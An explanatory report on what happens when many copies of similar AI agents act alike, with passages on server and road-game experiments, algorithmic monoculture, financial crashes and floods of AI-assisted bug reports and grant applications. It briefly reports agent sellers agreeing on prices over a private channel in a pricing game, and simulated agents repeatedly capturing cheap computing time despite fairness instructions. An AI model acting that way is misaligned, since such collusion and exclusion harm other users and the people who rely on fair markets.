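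Individual agents could do well while the group did badly. With room for only one agent, demand exceeded capacity in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed predictions won 84.2% of the time in the version with groups. An agent also wins this game by staying away when the resource is overloaded. Since overload was so common, these agents must have won mostly this way.

Overload was low when capacity was plentiful, but in the version with groups, some capacity went to waste because only three or four of the seven agents used the resource even when there was room for more. An evaluator who counted only overloads would miss this waste.

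These models are tiny by current standards and only supplied a forecast, while code outside them made the final decisions and formed the groups. Johnson argues that such models are realistic for devices without a reliable internet connection. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) also tested larger commercial models, which overloaded the resource 72.5% of the time, compared with 53.8% for small models. If four agents each tossed a coin to decide whether to use a resource with two places, they would overload it 31.25% of the time. The larger models therefore don't seem to avoid the problem, although the runs differed in more than model size.

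### Capacity that nobody uses

Agents that act alike can leave one resource idle while they crowd another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari simulated two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. A broke down and recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed A as unavailable. In one test, agents running on two models had used only B, and their instructions did not mention that A might recover. They never tried A in the 1,152 decisions they made after it recovered.

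The researchers then gave agents a true record of a successful request to A. Nine jobs remained, with one round to go. The servers could finish eight of them if, for example, seven agents chose A and two chose B. In four of the five models, practically every agent chose A. Server A processed six jobs and refused the rest, while B stood idle. Agents on the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B, the smaller server, and finished 4.88 jobs on average.

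The record was correct, and each agent that chose A acted on it sensibly. But if the other eight all chose A, the ninth had a six-in-nine chance of success there and would have been certain to succeed at B. Nine agents choosing independently could have averaged 7.40 finished jobs if each had chosen A with a probability of about 74%. Telling agents running on two of the models how many others were still waiting did not stop the crowding.

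The next experiment isolates the effect of correlation. The researchers showed agents a random number without saying what it was for. In one version, all nine agents in a group saw the same number. In the other, they rearranged the same numbers so that the nine agents in each group saw different ones.

| | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different numbers within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
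| GPT-6.1 Sol: jobs finished | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol: share choosing A | 100% | 74% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: jobs finished | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: share choosing A | – | 66% | 67% |

The last two columns come from identical sets of prompts, and the agents chose A about equally often in both. Only the grouping differed, yet Sol finished two more jobs per group when the agents in a group saw different numbers. Testing one agent at a time could not have detected this, as in the example of the two employers. When all the Sol agents in a group saw the same number, most groups sent every request to A, and the others sent most of theirs to B, where they finished only two to four jobs.

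Crowding does not always waste capacity. If only six jobs remained, A could process all of them. If the agents had one more round, those that A refused could try again. The researchers tested both changes with two other models, and the loss disappeared. An operator therefore needs to compare the number of requests with what a server can process before the deadline, not just check whether the agents agree.

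### One warning for every driver

The road game described earlier shows crowding and wasted capacity together. Ezaki and colleagues found that journeys averaged 64 minutes when the GPT agents received only the daily tip. When the agents were also warned that many drivers might follow the tip, they stayed off the emptier road, so the expected rush there did not happen and journeys averaged 95 minutes.

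Unlike the agents that flooded the job queue, these agents weren't helping themselves. With 47 of 50 agents on one road, the journey took 95 minutes, but an agent that switched roads alone would have needed only 26.

A warning can help if only some agents receive it. In groups of 20 where the agents saw the previous day's travel times, journeys averaged 71 minutes. When five of the 20 received the tip and warning instead, the average fell to 65 minutes, but it was 95 when all 20 were warned. The five tended to avoid the road most of the others preferred, so their choices partly offset the others' choices.

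Groups of 20 people who received the same warning averaged 62 minutes. The researchers also put 15 agents and five people in the same game. The people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. Compared with the all-human groups, the agents were 18 minutes slower and the people were 18 minutes faster. The 36-minute gap between them is therefore twice the time that an agent's user lost. This comparison is approximate because the researchers ran the all-human groups separately.

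With reasoning switched on, copies of the original GPT model no longer settled on one road, although the warning still made journeys longer. Copies of a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road even without the warning when run at the default reasoning level.

### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's whole harvest if every farm grows the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without such a shock, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the judgements it replaces.

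Suppose two firms each want to hire one person, and one applicant is outstanding. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's recruiters spot the outstanding applicant 60% of the time, and an algorithm does so 80% of the time. If both firms rely on recruiters, whose mistakes are independent, one of the firms hires this applicant 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²), so each firm has a 42% chance. If both use the algorithm, they either both spot the applicant or both miss them, so each firm's chance is half of 80%, or 40%.

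Each firm still has a reason to use the algorithm. A firm that adopts it alone raises its chance of hiring the outstanding applicant from 42% to 56%, and a firm that dropped it while its rival kept it would have a 36% chance. The direct effect of adoption is a gain of 14 points, but the global effect, when both firms adopt, is a loss of 2 points. Their combined result would be best if one used the algorithm and the other used recruiters, since one of them would then hire the outstanding applicant 92% of the time.

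The small loss in this example agrees with a recent analysis of hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much welfare a hiring market with shared advice can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. That conclusion may not apply to an overloaded server, which may leave many users with nothing, whereas a firm that overlooks the best applicant can still hire someone else.

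Agents from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Ezaki and colleagues gave the same 64 identifiers to GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models. These models made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time, compared with the 53% expected if they had chosen independently. That implies a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 between models from competing developers. Models that used the identifiers in other ways agreed less.

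### Anthropic's guidance for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) addresses a related problem. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them, because Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". It also gives scale as a reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgement, since errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations".

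The exercise is meant for users with different intentions, such as people who ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. It would work differently for nine copies of Claude choosing between two servers. No single choice is right for all nine, so the best policy is for each copy to choose at random with the right probabilities. Each copy would need a different source of randomness to do this.

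### Which remedies work

Random delays are a standard way to stop computers from all retrying at once. If each of 1,000 agents tossed a coin to decide whether to send its request now or a minute later, the chance of at least 550 requests in either minute would be about 0.2%.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested random timing on a classic computing puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs two forks to eat. If every agent picks up the fork on its left, nobody can eat. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in 90% of trials, compared with 13% for agents that acted at random. When instructed to wait a turn or two at random before reaching for a fork, the Gemini agents never got stuck in 20 trials, though with so few trials the true rate could still be as high as 16%.

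Telling agents to be random does not always work. Among the groups of four with a shared identifier, more than 60% were still unanimous when the agents were explicitly told to choose at random and independently. Giving each agent its own random number worked much better. In all 768 answers, agents on three models took part exactly when their number was below one third. But in the server experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored such numbers unless its instructions explained how to use them. Having ordinary software draw the random delay is safer than leaving it to the model.

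Using several models helps if their choices are unrelated. In the example of 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.1, dividing them equally among ten unrelated models would cut the chance of overload from 38% to 17%. The agreement between Sol and the Gemini models suggests that the real benefit could be much smaller. It may also depend on details that an operator would not think to check. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari found that GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries of the others' positions, but not when they read histograms. Claude agents showed the reverse pattern when they influenced each other strongly.

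A quota on requests would have reduced the flood in Anthropic's job queue. An agent limited to one request a minute sends 1/1,800 as many as one that sends 30 a second. But 1,000 agents could still send their one request at the same moment, so a quota works best with a rule for which agent goes where. In the fork puzzle, agents never got stuck in the trials where even-numbered agents reached right first and odd-numbered agents reached left. In the server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues told agents with a random number below 0.22 to use B and the rest to use A. Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and finished 7.46 jobs on average. They fell short of eight because the number of agents sent to B varied by chance. A scheduler that could see all nine jobs would avoid this variation. GPT-6 Luna did worse with a rule that assigned only the agents with low numbers than with no rule, because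 too many of the other agents also chose B.

Prices can divide up a limited resource if users value it differently. If 1,000 users value a slot at amounts spread evenly between nothing and $2, a price of 90 cents produces 550 requests. But if every agent assumes that a slot is worth $1, all 1,000 will ask at 99 cents and none at $1.01. Each agent therefore needs to know how urgent its user's job is. Prices can also let some agents shut out others. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that competed for cheap computing time and could pay a fee for priority. Some agents repeatedly captured the cheap capacity, leaving others with slower or unaffordable service. Instructions to behave fairly often did not prevent this.

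Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but says that its success depends on the model and on the agents' instructions. More discussion also helped in the fork puzzle, where agents still got stuck 87% of the time with one round of messages before each move, but never in 20 trials with three rounds. After one round, the agents may know what the others intend but have no chance to respond and divide up the forks. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) likewise reports that agents sharing a network tended to cooperate when their prompts covered several rounds and presented the game as one in which everyone could gain. A forum is risky in markets, however, because sellers could use it to agree on prices, as they did over a private channel in Anthropic's pricing game.

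## Trading programs that sell together

A server can handle only so many requests, and some fail when agents overload it. Willing buyers are also limited, so when trading programs all sell the same shares at once, the price falls until enough buyers appear. The shares lose value for everyone who holds them, including people who don't use a trading program.

Traders usually test a program on past prices before they risk money on it. The test assumes that the program could have traded at the recorded prices. But no program using its rule was selling when those prices were recorded. The test therefore shows, at best, what the rule would do for one small user.

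### One fund and fifty funds

Suppose many funds each hold $100 million of the same shares, and every $200 million sold lowers the price by 1%. A fund's program sells $2 million of shares each time the price falls by 1%, to limit the fund's losses. Bad news then lowers the price by 1%.

If only one fund has the program, its sale lowers the price by a further 0.01%, which costs it about $10,000. If fifty funds have it, they sell $100 million and the price falls by another 0.5%. That fall triggers sales of $50 million, which lower the price by 0.25%, and so on, until the price has fallen by 2% in total.

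| Funds with the program | Total fall in price | Loss for a fund with it | Loss for a fund without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – | $1.00 million |
| 1 | 1.01% | $1.01 million | $1.01 million |
| 50 | 2% | $1.98 million | $2.00 million |

When fifty people use the program, everyone loses nearly twice as much as they would if nobody used it. The program still seems to save each user $20,000, because they sell some shares before the price reaches its lowest point.

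*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) gives the general formula. If each 1% fall triggers sales that lower the price by a further κ%, an initial fall grows by a factor of 1/(1 − κ). Here κ is 0.01 with one user and 0.5 with 50. With 90 users it is 0.9, and an initial fall of 1% grows to 10%. With 100 users κ is 1, so each round of selling is as large as the last and the formula has no finite answer. Real falls end because funds run out of shares to sell or buyers arrive.

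Kohli notes that before the crash of October 1987, investors used rules like this to manage $60–90 billion of shares, selling as prices fell.

### August 2007: similar portfolios

From 6 to 9 August 2007, some of the most successful American hedge funds reported record losses. The losses were concentrated among funds that used computer models to pick shares. These funds bought shares their models ranked highly and bet against those ranked poorly, so a rise or fall in the whole market would hardly affect them. One Goldman Sachs fund reportedly lost more than 30% of its value in a week.

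In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) think that one or more large funds sold their holdings quickly, which moved prices against every fund with a similar portfolio and led some of those funds to sell too, to limit their losses. The researchers could not see any fund's trades, so they built five simple portfolios from well-known ways of ranking companies, such as by recent share performance or by accounting value relative to share price.

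All five portfolios had recovered nearly all of that week's losses by the end of Friday. But a fund that had borrowed heavily might not have survived long enough to benefit. With $8 of positions for each $1 of investors' money, the portfolio based on recent performance would have lost about 31% in two days. A fund that cut its positions at that point would have missed much of the recovery.

The simultaneous losses and the quick recovery are well established. Such a quick recovery suggests temporary selling pressure rather than bad news about the companies. Trading volume also fits this explanation. The five rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading activity between companies in early August, but had never explained more than 5% before July.

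Nobody outside the funds knows who sold first or why. A firm with losses on mortgages may have needed cash, or several managers may each have decided to borrow less as a precaution, without realising how many others held the same shares. Khandani and Lo also suspect that hedge funds that normally traded rapidly throughout the day withdrew from the market on 8 August, leaving fewer buyers. They call all their inferences "indirect, tentative, and speculative".

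The role of automation is therefore uncertain too. Computer models had led the funds to similar holdings, but people may have decided to sell. The funds' risk estimates certainly failed. Khandani and Lo quote Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If the estimates had been right, even one such move would have been almost impossible. The analyst Rothman concluded at the time that the models understated the risk because nobody had calibrated them for a market in which such funds affected the prices of one another's holdings.

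### 6 May 2010: a program that followed trading volume

The crash of 6 May 2010 began with a single large seller. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes a 2010 account by two American regulators. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion.

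The program aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. On an ordinary day this is sensible, because high volume usually means plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them, often to one another. If such trading raises the volume from 20,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute, the program doubles its sales from 1,800 to 3,600, even though no new long-term buyer has arrived. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies this feedback as the cause of the crash.

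By 2:45 p.m., the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, after which its price began to recover. Share prices took longer to recover. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were made at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Many came from ordinary investors, some of whom had left instructions to sell if a price fell below a set level. By 3:08 p.m., most prices were back to normal.

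Exchange records establish the size and timing of the sale, but researchers disagree about how much of the crash it explains. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that Waddell & Reed, the company widely named as the seller, said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day. In another article called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen offer suggestive evidence that the market became fragile because traders stopped linking prices on different exchanges. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with market manipulation that included placing, just before the crash, thousands of orders he planned to cancel. Whether those orders contributed to the crash is also disputed.

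The high-frequency traders' role is clearer than in 2007, because Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade. As prices fell, the 16 most active of these traders adjusted their holdings in much the same way as on the three previous days. They and the slower traders who also bought and resold within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. An early version of the study concluded that high-frequency traders didn't trigger the crash but made prices more volatile. They could have done so while trading much as usual, because quick reselling can do little harm in a normal market and more when buyers are scarce.

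The 2007 losses are a closer parallel to many copies of one agent than the events of 2010, because many funds held similar portfolios. In 2010, one program's rule interacted with the different rules other traders were using. Testing that program on old data would have missed the problem even if nobody else had used the program, because its own sales changed the trading volume it was following.

### AI agents that manage household savings

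Kohli's October 2026 paper simulates a market where AI agents manage people's investments. Each client's agent forecasts returns, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. The agents follow formulas instead of running on language models, but Kohli used measurements of real models to set how similar the agents' forecasts are.

The first result is a theorem. The average correlation between two clients' forecasts is

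(1 − h) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)H].

H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same company's model. It is 0.66 if the companies' shares of clients match their shares of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one company had 80.5%. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) estimates the correlation between different companies' models, ρ, at 0.48. The share of the variation in forecasts that comes from clients' personal circumstances is h, which Kohli assumes is 0.4.

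With these figures, the correlation is 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or about 0.49. By the variance formula from the server example, the average forecast of millions of clients varies as much as the average of about two independent investors' forecasts (1/0.49). If models from different companies remain this similar, adding companies can lower the correlation only to 0.6 × 0.48, or about 0.29, which is equivalent to about 3.5 independent investors. The correlation would reach that minimum if every client used a different company's model, making H zero.

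The simulation didn't support the inference that a market crash is more likely when one company dominates. Kohli measured how far the agents' trading lowered share prices over five days in the worst 1% of cases. When agents managed 5% of the market, prices fell by 1.4% in one set of runs and nearly 2% in another, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The effects of changing the set-up are more reliable, because Kohli ran each comparison with the same clients and the same news.

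| Change to the simulated market | Effect on the worst five-day falls (95% margin) |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular models instead of one dominant model | 0% (±5) |
| Agents spread each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Clients' agents have different risk limits | −52% (±6) |
| The last two changes, plus a limit on agents' total daily trading | −63% (±4) |

Forecasts mostly lead agents to sell one share and buy another, which hardly changes the market as a whole. The market falls because of automatic risk rules. In the main version, half of the agents sell when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve their clients' investments after a loss of 15%. These rules respond to public prices, so agents that use different models still sell together.

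Using different models does reduce the damage if one of them makes a serious error. When Kohli gave false bad news to the dominant model, which served 80% of clients, prices fell by 1.05%. They fell by 0.19% when the same news went to one of ten equally popular models. Kohli concludes that similar forecasts crowd agents into the same individual shares. The evidence that using more models would prevent this is weak, since switching to ten equally popular ones reduced the crowding by at most 5%.

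The multiplier of 1/(1 − κ) is also a theorem, but it assumes that doubling a sale doubles its effect on the price. The main simulation instead uses a square-root rule, under which a sale must be four times as large to have twice the effect, so later rounds of selling tend to fade. Even when Kohli used the theorem's assumption, gave every agent a risk rule and let agents manage 20% of the market, κ reached only about 0.06, which would enlarge a fall by about 6%. The simulated damage therefore comes mostly from the first wave of selling.

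Kohli also added agents to recorded share returns. With 10% of the market, they would have deepened the fall in early 2020 by 8.6 percentage points, from about 40% to 48%. In 2008, they would have slightly raised the lowest point, because they sold early and began buying again before the long decline ended. All these figures are simulated, for 20 large American companies. The model leaves out professional traders, who might buy when agents push prices too low, or sell ahead of the agents and make the fall worse.

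### What regulators have said

In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that advises financial authorities, listed "market correlations" among the dangers of AI in finance. In its October 2025 report on how to monitor the use of AI in finance, the Board called them "particularly difficult to monitor", partly because of limited data (Financial Stability Board, 2025, quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up*, 2025). Kohli cites several reports, including the Bank of England's 2025 report on AI, as warning of herding or dependence on a few suppliers.

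Oezcan (2025), a member of the same board's secretariat, gave reasons for calm in slides from November 2025, describing the growth of AI in finance as "not yet transformational" and saying that existing rules address many of the dangers. A survey of 938 American investors in March 2026, which Kohli cites, found that 62% used AI tools for investment decisions but only 22% used them to help with decisions about their portfolios. Even those 22% may not let an agent trade for them.

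Theorists disagree about the remedy. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that adding more trading agents on the same model doesn't spread the risk, and recommends either strictly limiting their total orders or using different models. Kohli's simulation supports the limit, but not using different models to protect against market-wide selling.

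### Measurements before a crisis

A regulator who knew each fund's holdings and selling rule could add up what all the funds would sell after a 1% fall. In the example of fifty funds, the total is $100 million, and multiplying it by the effect of sales on the price gives κ = 0.5. The overlap in holdings matters because fifty funds with different shares would not be selling into the same market. Checking the funds one by one would not be enough, because *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) shows mathematically that every program can pass its own audit while the market as a whole remains fragile.

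Regulators can also estimate how correlated orders are without seeing any individual's trades. As with requests to the server, the total varies more from day to day when the orders are correlated. Kohli shows that a regulator could still work out the correlation if investment companies reported only their totals, with random noise added for privacy.

However, correlation alone is a poor measure of the danger, because small orders do little harm even when they coincide. Kohli tested possible warning signs on 240 simulated markets, using the first half of each simulation to predict the worst falls in the second. Neither the correlation of orders nor the dominance of one model predicted much. An index that combined the variability of agents' total orders, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the differences in these falls between markets. Ordinary volatility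 would have given almost no warning, because the annual figure rose only from 19.5% to 19.7% when agents managed 15% of the market.

The effect of trades on prices can change quickly. By Khandani and Lo's measure, a $5,000 trade on 26 July 2007 moved a share's price as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July. This change came more than a week before the main losses and may have been a warning. It also means that an estimate of the effect from a calm month can be far too low in a crisis.

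A small pilot has to rely on such calm-market estimates. In the example, one fund's program adds 0.01 percentage points to a 1% fall. If the price also moves by about 1% a day for other reasons, it would take about 40,000 trading days, or 160 years, to distinguish that effect from zero. Multiplying the effect by fifty would give only half of the extra fall, because it leaves out the sales that the funds trigger in one another.

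Comparing funds with and without the program doesn't help either, because they all face the same price. Small random price changes can reveal spillovers in a freelance market, but here they would show only how investors respond to ordinary movements, not who would still buy during a mass sale. A pilot large enough to show that would deepen any crash that happened during it.

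## Institutions that receive bug reports, grant proposals and papers

Agents that write bug reports, grant proposals or papers compete for the time of the people who review them. An agent can produce a submission in minutes, but checking it may take a reviewer hours, and institutions can't add reviewers as fast as senders can add submissions. A tool that helps one sender can therefore overwhelm reviewers once many senders use it. The institution may then change its rules, often including those for people who never used the tool.

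### A queue with fixed capacity

Suppose 80 people each send an institution one submission a month, and its reviewers can handle 100 a month. An AI agent lets a person send two instead of one. In the simplest model of a queue, where submissions arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, the average time to an answer is 1/(c − a) months. Here c is the number of submissions the reviewers can handle in a month and a is the number that arrive.

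| People with an agent | Submissions a month | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 1.5 days |
| 1 | 81 | 1.6 days |
| 10 | 90 | 3 days |
| 19 | 99 | 30 days |
| 40 | 120 | Keeps growing, with 20 more unread each month |
| 80 | 160 | Keeps growing, with 60 more unread each month |

The first user gets twice as many submissions read, and everybody waits about two hours longer. With 10 users the wait is still tolerable, but with 19 it is ten times as long. If all 80 people use the agent, 720 submissions are unread after a year and a new one waits more than seven months. Scaling up the delay measured in a small pilot would badly underestimate these waits.

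The institution could limit everyone to one submission a month, which would bring the total back to 80. The limit would also block the second submission from someone who could have written two good ones unaided.

Whether the extra submissions are useful depends on what the institution does with them. More bug reports can be useful if somebody has time to read them, because every real security flaw is worth knowing about. But a funder with a fixed budget makes the same number of awards however many proposals it receives.

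### Security reports to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. It has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars and televisions among other things, but only a small team maintains it. The team used to pay a reward, or bug bounty, to people who reported real security flaws. During 2025 it received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist.

The technology news site LWN describes how Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, tried to stop AI-written bug reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting to it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. The project finally ended its bug bounty at the start of February 2026.

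Reports then became less frequent, though Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, thought it too early to judge why. The project had moved its reporting to a different website at the same time. It moved back in March, and large numbers of reports began arriving again, but most were now good. According to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate by April, and 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common. By late May the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*).

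Stenberg says that all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent, judging mainly from their length and wording. But some of the people who sent them would have found flaws without AI. If reports had otherwise stayed at their 2024 rate, AI would account for roughly 75% to 80% of those arriving in May. More than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend in what Stenberg calls an unscientific poll.

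Ending the bounty reduced the reward for sending false reports but could do little about true ones, which researchers may send for recognition or because they want the flaw fixed. By November 2026 the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with the roughly 50 Stenberg had predicted in April. Fixing them makes curl safer, but for each one somebody has to verify the claim, write a patch, work out which versions have the flaw and publish an explanation.

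In July 2026 the team accepted no vulnerability reports from anyone without a paid support contract, whether or not they used AI. Stenberg (2026) describes an immediate sense of relief. Maintainers went back to reviewing proposed features and filling gaps in the documentation. In effect the pause was a short switchback experiment, and it showed that the reports had been displacing this work, something that a count of fixed vulnerabilities would miss.

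A longer pause could have been dangerous. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's new scanner, reported a flaw that could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The team rated the flaw high severity but hard to exploit, and brought the next release forward.

Stenberg explains that since 26 October the curl project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. More than 90% of earlier submissions fell below high severity. The new rule gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws, so the flood of reports now also affects curl's users.

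Duplicates reduce the benefit further. Researchers with similar tools find the same flaws, and when curl announces a fix, many of them run AI models on the fix to look for related mistakes. If ten people report the same flaw, each has found a real vulnerability, but the team has ten reports to read and one flaw to fix. An evaluator who added up the vulnerabilities each user found would count that flaw ten times.

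### Limits on grant applications

In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited each principal investigator to six grant applications a year. It also stopped treating applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work. NIH (2025) cites evidence that AI had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round, but says that relatively few averaged more than six a year.

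The limit therefore affects only investigators who submit an extreme number of applications. If 10,000 investigators each went from one application a year to two, the reviewers' work would double, but nobody would reach the limit.

European funders have recorded a broader rise. *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, from the Research on Research Institute, which studies how funders work, describes a survey of 12 funders in several countries. They received 17% more applications in 2024 than in 2022, and 57% more in 2025. James Wilsdon, the institute's director, and Geraint Rees of University College London did the survey. Both think AI played a significant part because the increases began soon after ChatGPT launched. But they say it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" AI's contribution, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*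 (2026).

Most of the rise came in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. More capable models could explain the delay, but so could other events in 2025. Applications for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships rose from 10,360 in 2024 to 17,066 in 2025, according to Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions' *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025). Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* attributes this mainly to an EU campaign to recruit researchers after the United States cut science funding and restricted immigration.

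Whatever the cause, an applicant's chance of a fellowship fell from 16.4% to 9.6%, and proposals that scored as high as 97 out of 100 were not funded, according to the Science|Business article *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*.

Funders could partly separate these explanations with records they already hold. If AI saves people time, the same researchers should apply more often, whereas a recruitment campaign should mostly bring in new applicants. The 40 applications from one investigator fit the first explanation, but they are evidence about only a few people.

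The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research, shows how hard it can be to change the rules. Its panels used to handle 50 to 150 proposals each, and some now receive more than 250. In April 2026 it announced that unsuccessful applicants would have to wait an extra year before reapplying. Its president's letter, *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding* (Leptin, 2026), did not mention AI. Thirteen days later, after researchers objected, the ERC (2026) dropped the change for most of its grants.

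The ERC's own application figures for its Consolidator Grants, which support mid-career researchers, are also evidence against a simple AI explanation. Applications rose by about a third between the 2024 and 2025 calls, then fell by 2% in the 2026 call, although AI tools had continued to improve.

Individual applicants may still benefit from AI. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied confidential proposals from two large American universities and estimated from the wording of each abstract how much of it a language model had changed. At NIH, proposals at the upper quartile of AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those at the lower quartile. Because the comparison is between proposals by the same investigator, lasting differences in ability don't explain the gap, but the researchers do not claim that AI caused it. They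 found no such relationship at the National Science Foundation, another large American funder.

*LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding* (2026) examined companies' applications to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. By the end of 2024, around 40% of abstracts showed signs of AI-modified text. The study found no evidence that adopting AI had lowered a proposal's score when it compared repeated submissions of the same proposal. Proposals that relied heavily on AI did get lower scores, but the less innovative companies were more likely to use it.

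Neither study measures the global effect on applicants. Even if AI caused the 4-point advantage at NIH, that advantage would disappear once every applicant used AI equally well, as it did for the 100 job applicants. Changes in NIH's overall success rate can't show AI's effect either. The rate for established investigators fell from 27% to 20% in 2025, but AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that NIH had begun paying for multiyear grants in one lump sum, leaving less money for new ones.

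### Papers and conferences

AI conferences face some of the steepest increases in papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received about 15,700 papers in 2024 and 21,600 in 2025. ICLR received about 11,600 for its 2025 meeting and more than 19,000 for 2026. Much of this growth probably has nothing to do with AI writing tools. Submissions to NeurIPS had already nearly tripled between 2017 and 2020, before chatbots could write a usable paper, because more people were working in the field.

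The company Pangram Labs ran detection software on the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and classified about 1% as entirely AI-generated. That seems to rule out fully automatic papers as the main cause of the increase, but researchers who use AI to run experiments and polish drafts may also finish more papers.

Institutions have responded with different rules. IJCAI, a conference that meets in August 2026, introduced a $100 fee for each paper that shared an author with another submission. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication, stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. It said AI had made such papers quick to write. The fee discourages people from submitting many papers, whereas arXiv's rule also applies to a researcher who wrote a single review article by hand.

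### Do scientists who use AI publish more?

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 41.3 million papers to compare scientists who use AI with those who don't. The AI users published about three times as many papers, received nearly five times as many citations and became team leaders more than a year earlier. The study covers several waves of AI in the natural sciences, so most of the AI use it measured did not involve chatbots.

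The difference could arise even if AI helped no one. Hao and colleagues identified AI use from the papers themselves, so a scientist with more papers has more chances to be counted as a user. Suppose half of all scientists publish one paper over some period and the other half publish 20. Each paper has a 5% chance of using AI, whoever wrote it, and a scientist with at least one such paper counts as a user. Then 5% of the first group and 64% of the second count as users. Users average 18.6 papers, three times the non-users' average of 6.2.

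This calculation shows that selection alone could produce a gap that large, but not how much of the real difference comes from selection. Scientists with bigger teams or more money may also adopt new tools sooner. In an accepted version of the article, the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully determine whether AI caused the difference.

Comparing each scientist with themselves gives a much smaller figure. Qian and colleagues found that heavier use of language models in an investigator's grant abstracts was associated with about 5% more papers from NIH grants and no detectable difference at the National Science Foundation. The extra papers were not among the most cited. The study measured AI use only in the text of abstracts, not in the research itself, and covered only the first year or two of each grant. Investigators might also use more AI in years when they were more productive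 anyway. Even with these limits, the study suggests that the threefold difference does not reliably show how much one more scientist would gain.

For scientists collectively, however, AI use was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement with one another, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. Hao and colleagues suggest that current AI is mostly good at analysing existing data, which would draw scientists towards the same well-documented subjects. They note that this overlap could also make it easier to check results and reach practical solutions.

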